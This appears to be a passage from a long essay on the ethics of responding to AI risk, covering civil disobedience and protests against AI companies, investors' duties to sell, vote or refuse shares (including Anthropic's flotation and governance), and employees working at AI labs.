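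Thoreau's rule works better for boycotts than for taxes. Someone who withholds tax also withholds money from hospitals, and the state can usually collect it later with a penalty. A customer who thinks an AI company is doing wrong can legally cancel her subscription in a few minutes, as the QuitGPT campaign urged ChatGPT users to do in early 2026. One cancellation may not change what the company builds, but his argument does not depend on its effect. A person who needs the product for her job, or to cope with a disability, has a good reason to keep it.

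Thoreau went further when a law makes someone "the agent of injustice to another", and said that person should break it. In the benefits case, this applies less clearly to a taxpayer than to an official whose manager orders her to stop a payment to someone she knows is entitled to it.

### Breaking the law in public

The best-known conditions for breaking the law in protest come from *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, an extract from Rawls's 1971 book *A Theory of Justice*. He defines civil disobedience as a public, non-violent and conscientious act against the law, usually meant to change a law or policy. The protester appeals to the majority's sense of justice. She acts openly and accepts the punishment, which shows that she is sincere and still respects the legal system. She need not break the law she opposes. Someone protesting against foreign policy, for example, may have to trespass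 instead.

Rawls sets three conditions for civil disobedience. The injustice must be serious and clear, preferably a violation of basic liberties or a blatant denial of equal opportunity. Ordinary political appeals must have failed, though protesters need not keep repeating them forever. And if many groups have equally good cases, they should coordinate, because too much disobedience at once could damage a just constitution and keep any group from being heard. Someone who meets all three has a right to disobey, but must still consider whether it would be wise.

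Secret mass surveillance of citizens would probably meet the first condition, but the danger of extinction from AI fits it badly. Rawls thought that disputes about economic policy are best left to ordinary politics because they turn on "theoretical and speculative beliefs" and a mass of statistics, which makes it hard to show others that a law is clearly unjust. Disputes about how a future AI system will behave raise the same difficulty.

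Philosophers had a similar argument in the 1980s about American nuclear missiles in Western Europe. Ronald Dworkin thought it very hard to justify civil disobedience against the missiles, whatever one believed about deterrence. *Civil Disobedience and Nuclear Protest*, a reply with the same title as Dworkin's paper, takes up his challenge to show how such protest could be justified. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, Dworkin objected that the protesters appealed to judgements of policy instead of fundamental principles, and Robert Goodin answered that the line between justice and policy is flimsy. Goodin's point applies well to AI, because whether a company may put people at risk without their consent is a question of justice, even though the size of the risk is a question of fact.

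Critics also call civil disobedience undemocratic, since a minority that lost the argument tries to impose its view anyway. This objection is weaker where most people already want what the protesters want. Protesters who hold a sit-in for slower development can claim to speak for a majority that Congress has ignored, though their evidence is polls rather than a vote. Those demanding a permanent ban cannot claim majority support. The objection also assumes that the majority can correct its mistakes later, as it can by repealing a bad tax, but nobody could reverse a catastrophe that killed everyone.

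That last argument is powerful, but anyone who predicts a disaster can use it. Suppose one group blocks the door of an AI laboratory because it believes AI may kill everyone, and another blocks the door of the regulator because it believes millions of patients will die if AI is delayed. Both groups are sincere, and Rawls holds that if one minority may disobey, so may any other in a relevantly similar position. A protest that asked for something both groups could accept, such as independent tests or a vote in Congress, would be easier to defend than one that tried to stop the work by force of numbers.

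Robert Jubb points out in *Disaggregating Political Authority* (2019) that Rawls's conditions are meant only for nearly just societies, and that most present societies may not qualify. If the United States does not, American protesters have more freedom than Rawls's three conditions suggest. But they would still need a reason to think that the law they break, or the policy they oppose, is seriously wrong.

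### When resistance becomes a duty

Rawls mostly explains when people may break the law, but Delmas argues that they sometimes must. She argues that each of four common reasons for obeying the law can also require resistance.

The first is a duty to support just institutions, which Delmas thinks includes mending their defects. One such defect is officials keeping the public ignorant of something important, and she defends Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance on this ground. The second is fairness. In *Political Resistance* (2014), Delmas argues that people should resist unjust schemes from which they benefit. Leaving such a scheme is often too great a burden, so they should work to reform it. AI users who benefit from the badly paid work of data labellers may be in this position.

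Her third reason is the duty to help people in evident danger of severe harm when the risk to the helper is not excessive. A neighbour who knows that a claimant is about to lose her home because of the benefits agent should help her appeal. Her last reason is that members of a political community owe one another respect for their dignity. When the state treats claimants as a backlog, the dissenter might owe it to them, as fellow citizens, to protest.

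*Getting the duty to resist right* (2023) objects to deriving a duty to disobey from the reasons for obeying. The objection seems right. If fairness gives me a reason to obey fair laws, it may give me no reason to obey unfair ones, but that would leave me free to disobey, not obliged to. The duty to help people in danger avoids this problem because it requires action whatever the law says. But it applies to evident dangers, so it supports helping the claimants much more clearly than it supports breaking the law over a disputed risk of extinction.

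Delmas counts petitions, strikes, boycotts and lawful campaigning as resistance, so many people could fulfil the duty to resist without breaking any law. A review of *A Duty to Resist* raises the concern that victims usually suffer most when a struggle fails. The reviewer suspects that resistance is a duty for privileged people but a right for oppressed people, who should decide for themselves when to take the risk. This seems fair to the claimants, who should not have to risk their income to show that they object to losing it.

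### Does protest work?

A duty to protest is easier to defend if protest sometimes works. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. About 53 per cent of the non-violent campaigns succeeded, against 26 per cent of the violent ones. Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign had failed in which at least 3.5 per cent of the population took part at its peak, or about 12 million people in the United States today.

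Later work has weakened these findings. Chenoweth identified two exceptions to the 3.5 per cent rule, in Brunei and Bahrain, and reported that the success rate of non-violent campaigns had fallen below 34 per cent in the 2010s, though violent campaigns did much worse. Alexei Anisin argued in 2020 that the data omitted many campaigns and counted some as non-violent although their supporters had rioted. Comparing violent and non-violent campaigns also cannot prove that non-violence caused the success, since people may choose peaceful methods where they already expect to win. Campaigners for AI regulation want a law rather than a new government, so the figures are at best a rough guide for them.

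The campaign for a nuclear freeze is a closer comparison. In 1980, the American researcher Randall Forsberg called for the United States and the Soviet Union to jointly stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Up to a million people rallied for a freeze in New York in June 1982, and that autumn voters approved one in eight of the nine states that held referendums. The House of Representatives passed a weakened resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected a freeze. Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states in the 1984 election.

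In 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty abolishing a whole class of missiles, though there was never a freeze. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the peace movement much of the credit for the turn towards arms control. Others give more credit to Gorbachev, or to Reagan's military build-up. The movement probably made it easier for Reagan to negotiate, but nobody can say how much this mattered.

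The freeze had broad support in the polls, as slowing AI does now, but this was not enough to decide an election. It was a simple demand, and governments could at least partly check compliance from a distance. "Slow down" is vaguer, and training a model is harder to detect than testing a missile. However, the Los Angeles Times reports that leaders of AI companies are themselves calling for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. President Trump has resisted one because he fears that China would gain an advantage.

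### Protests against AI companies

Protests against AI companies have been much smaller. In June 2025, the campaign group PauseAI demonstrated outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing the company of breaking a promise about safety testing. Members of another group, Stop AI, blocked the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco office, and police arrested several of them. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office and Michaël Trazzi outside Google DeepMind's in London, but neither company stopped its work.

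Trazzi asked Google DeepMind to say publicly that it would stop releasing frontier models if the other leading companies agreed to do the same. A company that says it is racing only because its rivals are should find this easy to promise. His method, a hunger strike, is more controversial than his demand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gandhi considered hunger strikes coercive and violent but accepted some fasts as a peaceful way to persuade. Whether or not hunger strikes are coercive, nobody has a duty to starve. Lackey describes a graduate student who sacrifices a great deal to speak out against sexual violence while secure professors keep quiet, and says the student goes beyond her duty. The hunger strikers also went beyond theirs, and a professor who admires them might consider whether she has spoken out herself.

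In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred, two philosophers in Oslo, propose a more ambitious plan to use anger about lost jobs to win an international ban on frontier AI research. They think mass unemployment would be harder to dismiss than an AI accident, and would bring in trade unions and small businesses that otherwise take little interest in AI safety. The October poll lends their plan some support, since Americans were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to want it to keep AI under human control.

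Workers might adapt to slow automation without organising. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that campaigners may at first have to support faster automation and oppose measures that would soften it. Workers, they write, "need to feel the pain". They admit that this is ethically dubious, and that mass unemployment could also lead to authoritarian government or war. They defend the strategy by arguing that business ethics usually allows firms to replace workers with machines, partly because automation benefits almost everyone in the long run.

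Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne proposed using AI accidents to win support for a ban, but they doubt the plan would work. They know of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation in an industry. The Luddites failed to keep machines out of English textile mills, although New Jersey still bans self-service petrol. Unrest in Europe would not change policy in China, and the more an economy relies on AI, the harder AI is to give up.

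There is nothing wrong with helping workers organise when they are already losing their jobs, and it may be the best way to turn public unease into votes. Deliberately making their losses worse is wrong because the plan depends on their suffering. A firm that automates doesn't usually need its workers to suffer, and the comparison with business leaves out this difference. The plan would also require some campaigners to speed up automation while others led the protests against it, and Sterri and Skjelbred concede that it might be self-defeating if people found out. Rawls's protester, by contrast, acts in public and gives her reasons to the people she hopes to persuade.

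### Duties, options and violence

The case that citizens have a duty to speak out or resist grows stronger as the facts become more certain, the wrong becomes clearer, and the sacrifice required gets smaller.

| Action | Is it a duty? | What would excuse someone |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the basics | Yes, for almost everyone | Illness, exhaustion or hidden facts |
| Correcting a falsehood | Sometimes, and strictly if only she can prevent serious harm | Others have done it, or she would face reprisals |
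| Voting and writing letters | Yes, from time to time | She is busy with another serious injustice |
| Boycotting a company | Only if the wrong is clear and she can manage without the product | Dependence on the product |
| Lawful protest | Usually optional, but harder to refuse for people with time, security and influence | Caring for others, or risk to her job |
| Peaceful lawbreaking | Optional against a clear injustice, and a duty mainly when the law orders her to wrong someone | Severe punishment, or little chance of helping |

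Theusch could meet these duties in a few evenings a year. Senators and famous scientists would have to do more, because they can do far more with less sacrifice.

The list excludes violence, although some people defend it in other causes. Delmas argues that Martin Luther King's movement benefited because its opponents feared the militants who might take its place. John Morreall defends a bystander who attacks a slave owner to stop him catching a runaway. But that bystander can see who is in danger and who threatens them, and knows that force may set the victim free. Someone who attacked an AI researcher would do certain harm to prevent an uncertain one. Even if the chance of extinction were 10 per cent, the attack would do nothing to reduce it, because the company would replace the researcher and the government would probably protect the company. Peaceful methods also remain open. Most of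 the public already wants AI to slow down, and an attack could easily lose the campaign that support.

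## What do investors owe, and should they sell, vote or refuse to buy?

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and on 21 December it will join the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange. More than 200 investment products with over $800 billion in assets track the index, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Enter Nasdaq-100 Alongside December Reconstitution* (2026). If the nurse's pension fund is one of them, it will buy Anthropic shares on her behalf in December without asking her. She will then own a small part of a company whose prospectus warned of existential risks to humanity.

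She could move her savings, tell the fund how to vote, or leave things as they are. Someone who chooses her own shares could also refuse to buy these. Whether any of this is a duty depends on why owning a share should make anyone answerable for what a company does.

### Why an owner might be answerable

The most direct reason an investor might owe something is that she supplied the money. An investor who buys newly issued shares pays for computers and staff, and on Lepora and Goodin's account she may be complicit if she knows the money will support a wrong. Alphabet (2026) told investors in June that it expected to raise about $85 billion by selling new shares, including $10 billion to the investment group Berkshire Hathaway. Someone who bought existing Alphabet shares from another investor gave the company no money. At most, she helped keep the share price up, which is useful to a company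 that pays its staff in shares or plans to issue more.

Anthropic's flotation included both kinds of sale. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), existing shareholders were selling alongside the company, and the company would receive none of the money from their shares.

An owner may also profit from a wrong she did nothing to cause. Suppose the company in the benefits case saved money by cutting its tests, and its share price rose. Part of the nurse's gain then came at the claimants' expense. This is a reason for her to accept a loss when the company compensates them, but it is hardly a reason to blame her. She would still have reason to accept a loss if she sold the shares at the higher price, since she would keep the gain.

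A vote gives an owner some power over the company, so her silence is easier to criticise. The number of votes she has matters a great deal. A founder who controls most of the votes can stop almost anything the board does, so he is answerable in much the same way as an executive. A saver in an index fund usually has no vote, because the fund votes the shares.

Finally, an owner may endorse the company. A church or university that openly holds shares lends the company some of its reputation, and a famous investor who buys a large stake encourages others to buy. Nobody learns anything about the nurse's opinions from her holding. Kutz would ask whether each investor means to take part in the company's project. A venture investor who advises the founders surely does, while the nurse may not know that the project exists.

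| Investor | Supplies new money? | Profits? | Votes? | Endorses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder with control | Sometimes | Enormously | Decides the result | Yes |
| Venture investor | Yes, when few others will | A lot, if the company succeeds | Often has a board seat | Yes |
| Pension fund | Only when it buys new shares | Yes, for its members | Yes, with a small share | Somewhat, if it chose the shares |
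| Index-fund saver | Hardly | A little | Usually through the fund | No |
| Second-hand buyer | No | Depends on the stake | Yes, unless the shares carry no votes | Only if she is well known |

### The UN's scale and Norway's rule

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, offer a more official way to sort these cases, by whether a business causes a harm, contributes to it, or is only directly linked to it through a business relationship. A business that causes harm must stop and help repair it. One that contributes must stop contributing, use its influence on the others involved, and help with the repair. One that is only linked to the harm does not have to help repair it, but must use what influence it has and try to gain more, for instance by joining with other investors. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship,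 after weighing how severe the harm is and how leaving would affect the victims.

A pension fund with a small stake is normally only linked to what a company does, but it still has responsibilities. In 2013 the Norwegian body that hears complaints against multinational companies found that the managers of Norway's state fund had responsibilities as a minority shareholder in POSCO, a South Korean steelmaker with a disputed project in India. The UN human rights office said in 2017 that a bank that knows of a continuing abuse by a client, and over time takes no reasonable steps in response, may come to contribute to it. This is close to Nussbaum's view that people become blameworthy if they put off a forward-looking duty for too long.

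The principles cover possible harms as well as actual ones, and businesses that follow them should deal with the most severe first. A catastrophe from AI would come first if it were likely enough, but the principles set no threshold of probability. An investor who doubts the danger and one who fears it could therefore both claim to be following them.

Norway's fund, which invests the country's oil wealth, also has an ethical rule that lets it exclude a company if there is an unacceptable risk that the company contributes to or is responsible for serious violations, such as grave human rights abuses. An ethics council first asks whether the company contributes to the violation. If it does, the state regards continued ownership as a form of complicity. Past misconduct counts mainly as evidence of what the company will do next. The fund also excludes companies for making certain products, regardless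 of their conduct. For example, it excluded Boeing and Lockheed Martin for their part in producing nuclear weapons.

The second step is doubtful if complicity requires a contribution, because a fund that bought its shares from other investors has given the company almost nothing. The rule makes more sense as a way of refusing to profit from certain things or be associated with them. Following it can also be expensive. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended new ethical exclusions pending a review, after the government warned that the rules might force the fund to sell the largest American technology companies. A country may reasonably hesitate to sell so much of its savings, but if it sets the rule aside because a holding is large, then avoiding complicity was perhaps never the rule's only purpose.

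### Leaving or staying to argue

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman named the two main responses to a disappointing organisation. Exit means leaving, as when a customer changes shops or a shareholder sells. Voice means staying and trying to change things. Hirschman saw that each can weaken the other. The people who care most about a decline in quality are often the first to leave, so the organisation loses its best critics. But complaints carry more weight when the person complaining could leave. An index fund has to hold whatever is in the index, and the board knows this, so the fund can't strengthen its complaints by threatening to sell.

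*Exit versus Voice* (2022), by Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, uses a model to compare selling shares with voting them. In the model, companies can choose a more expensive method that does less harm, and some investors care at least a little about other people's welfare. If most investors do, voting produces the best result for society. Selling doesn't, because when concerned investors sell, the price dips and selfish investors buy, which undoes much of the effect. If most investors are purely selfish, selling works better than voting, though neither usually achieves the best result.

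The reasoning about votes is easier to follow with numbers. Let *s* be the fraction of a company that an investor owns, *D* what a safeguard would cost the company, and *H* the harm to others it would prevent. Let *k* be the value she puts on a dollar belonging to someone else, compared with one of her own. If her vote decides the matter, she should support the safeguard when

*k* × [*H* − (1 − *s*) × *D*] > *s* × *D*.

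Suppose the company is worth $1.5 trillion, and a safeguard that costs it $10 billion would prevent $30 billion of harm. The nurse owns $1,500 of the company, or one billionth. The safeguard would cost her $10 and leave everyone else $20 billion better off in total, so she should vote for it even if she values a stranger's dollar at a billionth of her own. A founder who owns a tenth of the company would lose $1 billion, so he would support the safeguard only if he valued a stranger's dollar at about 5 cents or more.

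Small owners lose little by being generous, and modest altruism among them would be enough to change what companies do. An investor whose fund holds the whole market also has a selfish reason to want that change, because a disaster caused by one company would damage the others in the fund.

AI companies fit the model badly, though. It assumes that investors know how much harm a safeguard would prevent, but people dispute this about AI. It also assumes that the majority of owners can win a vote. Where a founder holds most of the votes, the nurse's generosity can't change the result. The founder's majority cancels the effect of an outside vote, much as unsold stock absorbs a purchase in Budolfson's T-shirt example, except that no number of outside votes can overcome the majority.

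### What selling does to a company

Selling is supposed to hurt a company by raising its cost of capital, the return investors require to fund it. If enough people refuse to hold the shares, the remaining investors must hold more than they otherwise would, and they want a higher return for the extra risk.

In *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021), Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated how much a firm's cost of capital rises when some investors shun its shares. The effect depends on what share of wealth those investors hold, how much of the market they shun, and how closely the shunned shares move with the rest. Their estimate, from American data, is less than 0.005 percentage points. Ethical investors would need to hold over 80 per cent of all investable wealth to raise the cost of capital by more than one percentage point. Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that such investors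 should buy shares and use their votes.

The standard model of share prices gives a similar sum for a single company:

Rise in required return = *P* × *V* × *f* × (1 − *r*²) × *e* / (1 − *e*)

*P* is the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe assets, *V* is the variance of the company's returns divided by the market's, *f* is the company's fraction of the market, *r* is the correlation between its returns and those of other shares, and *e* is the fraction of wealth that refuses to hold it. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offer price, so *f* is 1 per cent if all the world's shares are worth $150 trillion. Suppose also that *P* is 5 per cent, *V* is 4 and *r* is 0.6. If a tenth of all wealth refuses, the rise is

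5% × 4 × 0.01 × 0.64 × 1/9 = 0.014 percentage points.

The last column below applies the rise to the $81.3 billion that buyers paid in the flotation, as if the company had received all of it.

| Wealth that refuses to hold the shares | Rise in required return | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0013 points | $1 million |
| 10% | 0.014 points | $12 million |
| 50% | 0.13 points | $104 million |
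| 90% | 1.2 points | $937 million |

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the company's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, or $12 million about every hour and a half. Other assumptions would change the figures, but only very different ones would mean that a boycott by a tenth of the world's investors would affect the company much.

That calculation applies to shares that anyone can buy. A start-up that needs money from one of a dozen venture funds may not find a replacement if several of them refuse. On the fourth day of the sales tour for Anthropic's flotation, investors had ordered roughly six times as many shares as the company was offering, according to NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom*, so there were plenty of replacements for any investor who refused. Refusing to invest has the most effect early, when investors also know least about what the company will become.

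Supporters of divestment reply that raising companies' cost of capital was never its main purpose. Atif Ansar, Ben Caldecott and James Tilbury, who studied earlier campaigns in *Stranded Assets and the Fossil Fuel Divestment Campaign* (2013), expected the direct financial effect to be small but thought the stigma could do real damage. Almost every campaign they reviewed, including those against tobacco and apartheid South Africa, was followed by laws restricting the targeted companies. Stigma can also put off customers and recruits. In *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026), an Alphabet investor said he worried about students who had pledged not to work there.

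This reply is plausible but hard to test, because campaigners tend to choose companies that are already unpopular, and legislators might have acted against them anyway. It also supports only some sales, since a university that sells its AI shares and explains why may influence others, but the nurse stigmatises nobody if she quietly switches funds. Campaigns also do not always stigmatise the worst offender. A campaign against the company that talks most openly about danger could help a rival that says less.

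### How shareholders voted in 2026

On 5 June 2026 Alphabet's shareholders voted on Proposal 11, which asked for a report on gaps in the company's oversight of customer data and how those gaps could lead Google's products to help governments with surveillance, censorship and targeting. Nolan explains that investors wanted to know whether Google could see how governments used its cloud and AI tools, and whether it would step in if it found misuse. They cited Project Nimbus, Google's $1.2 billion contract with the Israeli government. Norway's fund backed the proposal against management's wishes, as did a coalition of more than 40 investors who together manage $1.15 trillion.

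It received 6 per cent of the vote. The coalition was large, but its members held only about $2.2 billion of Alphabet's shares, or 0.05 per cent of the company. The main obstacle, though, was Alphabet's dual-class share structure, which *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, describes. Class A shares carry one vote each. Class B shares, which insiders hold, carry ten votes each, so they make up 6.9 per cent of the shares but 58.9 per cent of the votes. Class C shares make up 45 per cent of the total and carry no votes. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control 52.7 per cent of the votes.

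Meta and Shopify give their founders similar advantages. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) puts founder control at Meta at 60.8 per cent. At Shopify, an investor group asked the company to pledge to respect human rights in the use of AI. The board called the proposal a "solution in search of a problem". BetaKit's *Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal* (2026) reports that shareholders rejected it by 86.14 to 13.86 per cent.

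| Proposal | Support | Estimated support among outside holders |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet: data oversight and government use | 6.0% | 18.5% |
| Alphabet: report on AI misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet: oversight of AI training data | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet: one vote for every share | 31.1% | 95.9% |
| Meta: oversight of AI training data | 10.2% | At least 26% |
| Meta: one vote for every share | 26.5% | At least 67% |
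| Shopify: responsible AI | 13.9% | 26.7% |

The Alphabet estimates assume that insiders cast every Class B vote with the board, and the Meta figures assume the same of the company's founder. The Shopify estimate comes from the group that filed the proposal.

Every proposal about AI in the table would still have failed if each share had carried one vote. The founders' voting majorities explain why outsiders could not pass the proposal for equal voting rights, but most outsiders did not want the AI reports either. At Amazon, whose founder has no such majority, the most popular AI-related proposal was about how data centres would affect the company's climate targets, and it received 18.4 per cent. Average support for AI proposals at the three companies fell from 21.4 per cent in 2024 to 7.6 per cent in 2026. Glass Lewis thinks investors are reluctant to overrule a board unless someone has identified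 a clear problem and a sensible solution.

Broccardo, Hart and Zingales's hopeful result holds only if a majority of investors are concerned, and these votes show little sign of such a majority. Many investors may care about the harm and still doubt that another report would reduce it. The wording of Proposal 11 may also have narrowed its appeal. In the text reproduced in PRI's *Risks Arising From Gaps in Oversight of Customer/User Data*, shareholders ask about operational, reputational, regulatory and legal risks to Alphabet. The people whom a government might watch or target appear only as a source of risk to the company.

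Shareholders can influence a company without winning a vote. The Quebec investor group MÉDAC asked 14 Canadian companies to sign the government's AI code of conduct. It lost nine votes, but BetaKit reports that it withdrew other proposals after talking to the companies. Resisting shareholders can also be expensive for a company. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety, after resisting shareholders who had raised the subject for years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Those shareholders didn't protect the children in time, but they made it much harder for Meta's directors, and for the funds that kept voting with them, to claim they hadn't been warned.

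### Fewer chances to vote

American shareholders may soon lose the usual way of raising such questions. Under Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a company must include an eligible shareholder's proposal in the voting papers it sends to all shareholders. A shareholder who has held $2,000 of shares for three years qualifies. An investor could therefore sell nearly everything, keep $2,000 of shares, and still submit proposals. Nearly all proposals are advisory, so even a majority vote usually does not bind the board.

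For decades, a company that wanted to leave a shareholder proposal off its ballot would ask the SEC's staff whether they objected. In November 2025 the staff stopped giving an opinion on most of these requests, and in August 2026 they stopped altogether. Gibson Dunn's *Shareholder Proposal Developments During The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026) counts 640 proposals in the 2026 season, 20 per cent fewer than the year before. Companies excluded about the same proportion, roughly a quarter, but the change seems to have mattered at Amazon. Glass Lewis found that four proposals Amazon had tried to exclude in 2025 still reached a vote, while none of the seven it tried to exclude in 2026 did.

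In September the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8. Its fact sheet, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), argues that the rule exceeds the agency's legal authority and that state law and companies' own documents should govern shareholder proposals. But no state currently requires companies to publish these proposals, according to Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*. Without the rule, shareholders could still raise a proposal at a meeting, but they would generally have to prepare and send their own voting papers. Public comments closed on 20 November. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8 And Streamline Proxy Solicitation Procedural Requirements* (2026) said the SEC would probably adopt the change, though opponents might sue.

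The SEC may be right about its legal powers, but the change would leave influence over companies mostly to investors rich enough to run a campaign. A small shareholder cannot have a duty to use a power she has lost. Large funds would keep their power, and would have less excuse for leaving the work of influencing companies to a church pension plan with a few thousand dollars of shares.

### What Anthropic told its buyers

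Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each in its flotation. Technology companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale, so shareholders in Alphabet, Google's parent company, also indirectly own a little of Anthropic.

Nearly a third of Anthropic's prospectus described risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Its best-known warning was of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but many reports left out the condition attached to it. Western Standard's *Anthropic’s IPO filing cautions AI could pose risks to humanity* prints the full sentence, in which sufficiently advanced AI could pose these risks if companies do not develop and run it with appropriate safeguards. This is milder than warning that Anthropic's own product may kill everyone. But Anthropic also conceded in the filing that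 new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them and protect against their dangers, so a careful reader could not take the safeguards for granted.

Investors have less excuse for not knowing the risks when the prospectus warns of them. Someone who put $100,000 into the flotation should at least have read the risk summary. But the prospectus gave no probability, and Mowshowitz complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. A buyer who had also read Hubinger's estimate of the danger had more reason to hesitate than one who had read only the prospectus. The nurse, whose fund buys automatically, has never seen the prospectus or the estimate.

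Investors can accept a company's risks only for themselves. American law makes companies warn investors so that they can decide whether to risk their own money. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) points out that nobody asked everyone else whether they accept the risk, though they would share in a catastrophe and get none of the profits. Chakravorti's *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (2026) proposes a second prospectus that would set out the risks to the public. This would help citizens and regulators judge the company, but it would not amount to consent unless they could also refuse.

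Some buyers will have read the warning and concluded that a careful company deserves their money. This is the race argument again, and it needs evidence about what Anthropic will do as well as what rivals would do. Mowshowitz reads the filing as making AI that helps to build better AI the core of the business, and as committing the company to slow down only if the rest of the industry does. The buyer is therefore funding speed as well as care, and has to believe that the benefits of the care outweigh the risks of the speed.

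In one respect, disclosure reduces what a buyer can demand. Anthropic states in the filing that it may make decisions that conflict with its shareholders' financial interests. It also states that it limited the release of its model Mythos because of its hacking abilities, and may have given up revenue as a result. Anyone who bought shares on these terms has little ground to complain if the company delays a profitable product because it is unsafe.

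### What power the trust leaves to shareholders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated mission of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The company created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, to help hold directors to this duty. The prospectus describes how votes are divided.

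| Shares | Who holds them | What the votes can do |
|---|---|---|
| Class T | The trust | Elect and remove a majority of the board |
| Class F | The seven co-founders, through one share | Cast 50.1% of the votes on most other matters |
| Class A | The public | Cast one vote per share on those matters |
| Class N | Mainly business partners | Almost nothing |

A separate class gives employees a vote on a few matters. If every public shareholder supported a proposal and the founders opposed it, the proposal would get at most 49.9 per cent of the vote and fail. Public shareholders also cannot choose the majority of the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that once most of the founders have gone and their special share has lapsed, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so replacing the board will take longer.

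Public shareholders therefore seem to have less power to make Anthropic put profit before safety than critics fear. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, warns that they will push for this, but also quotes the law professor Ann Lipton, who says that the trust and the founders hold the power. Investors can still punish the company by selling, and a low share price would make it harder to keep staff or raise money, but they cannot outvote the trust and the founders. This protects the mission if most investors care mainly about returns, but it also means that shareholders who want more caution cannot get it by voting.

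The trust is supposed to provide that caution. Its trustees have real power because they can remove directors, but Mowshowitz finds that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He thinks it looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. A former employee quoted by Tangermann doubts that the trust has any meaningful power. Nobody outside the company has yet seen it oppose the founders on an important decision, so it is hard to know whether it would.

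Shareholders have one power that other people lack, even those the company harms. Under Delaware law, holders of at least $2 million of shares in a listed public benefit corporation can together sue its directors for failing to balance interests as the law requires. The courts give directors wide discretion, so such a suit would probably fail unless the directors had not considered the balance at all or had a conflict of interest. A large pension fund could still threaten to sue if the board released a model without considering its safety staff's objections.

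### Sell, vote or refuse

Someone who thinks an AI company is doing serious wrong has good reason not to buy its shares, even though her refusal will change almost nothing. Williams's George had to weigh his principles against his family's income, but an investor can choose from thousands of other companies, so a modest reason is enough for her to refuse. Someone who thinks the company is reasonable but imperfect has a much weaker reason to refuse, and she may do more good by owning shares if her vote could count.

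A venture investor has the most influence before she signs. She can make her money conditional on independent tests or a safety committee with the power to stop a release, and decline to invest if the founders refuse. If she invests without asking for such terms, she cannot later use founder control as an excuse for being powerless, because she agreed to that control.

Pension funds should usually vote before they sell. Their trustees owe members a decent return, but voting for a sensible safeguard costs the members almost nothing. A fund can also vote against directors and publish its reasons. If a serious wrong continues and the founders can defeat every proposal, the case for keeping the shares is weak, and by selling publicly the fund at least shows lawmakers that shareholders could not fix the problem.

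The nurse may be able to direct how her fund votes her shares. *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026) reports that more than 900 funds let savers do this, up from about 400 a year earlier, and that over 400,000 people have enrolled. If her fund offers this, she could choose a voting policy in a few minutes, and if it doesn't, she could ask for it. She has no duty to give up her employer's contributions to avoid owning a few dollars' worth of Anthropic.

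## May someone who thinks AI dangerous work for a company that builds it?

An employee contributes more to an AI company than the nurse's savings do, and usually knows far more than the nurse about the danger. Joe Carlsmith and Jacob Coxon both knew a great deal about it and thought AI might kill everyone. Carlsmith took a job at Anthropic in November 2025, and Coxon resigned from the company ten months later.

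Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, mostly studying the risks of advanced AI. Anthropic then hired him to help write Claude's constitution, which describes the character and conduct the company wants its model to have. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he put at a double-digit percentage the chance that this kind of technology will destroy humanity's future. He wrote that nobody had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone.

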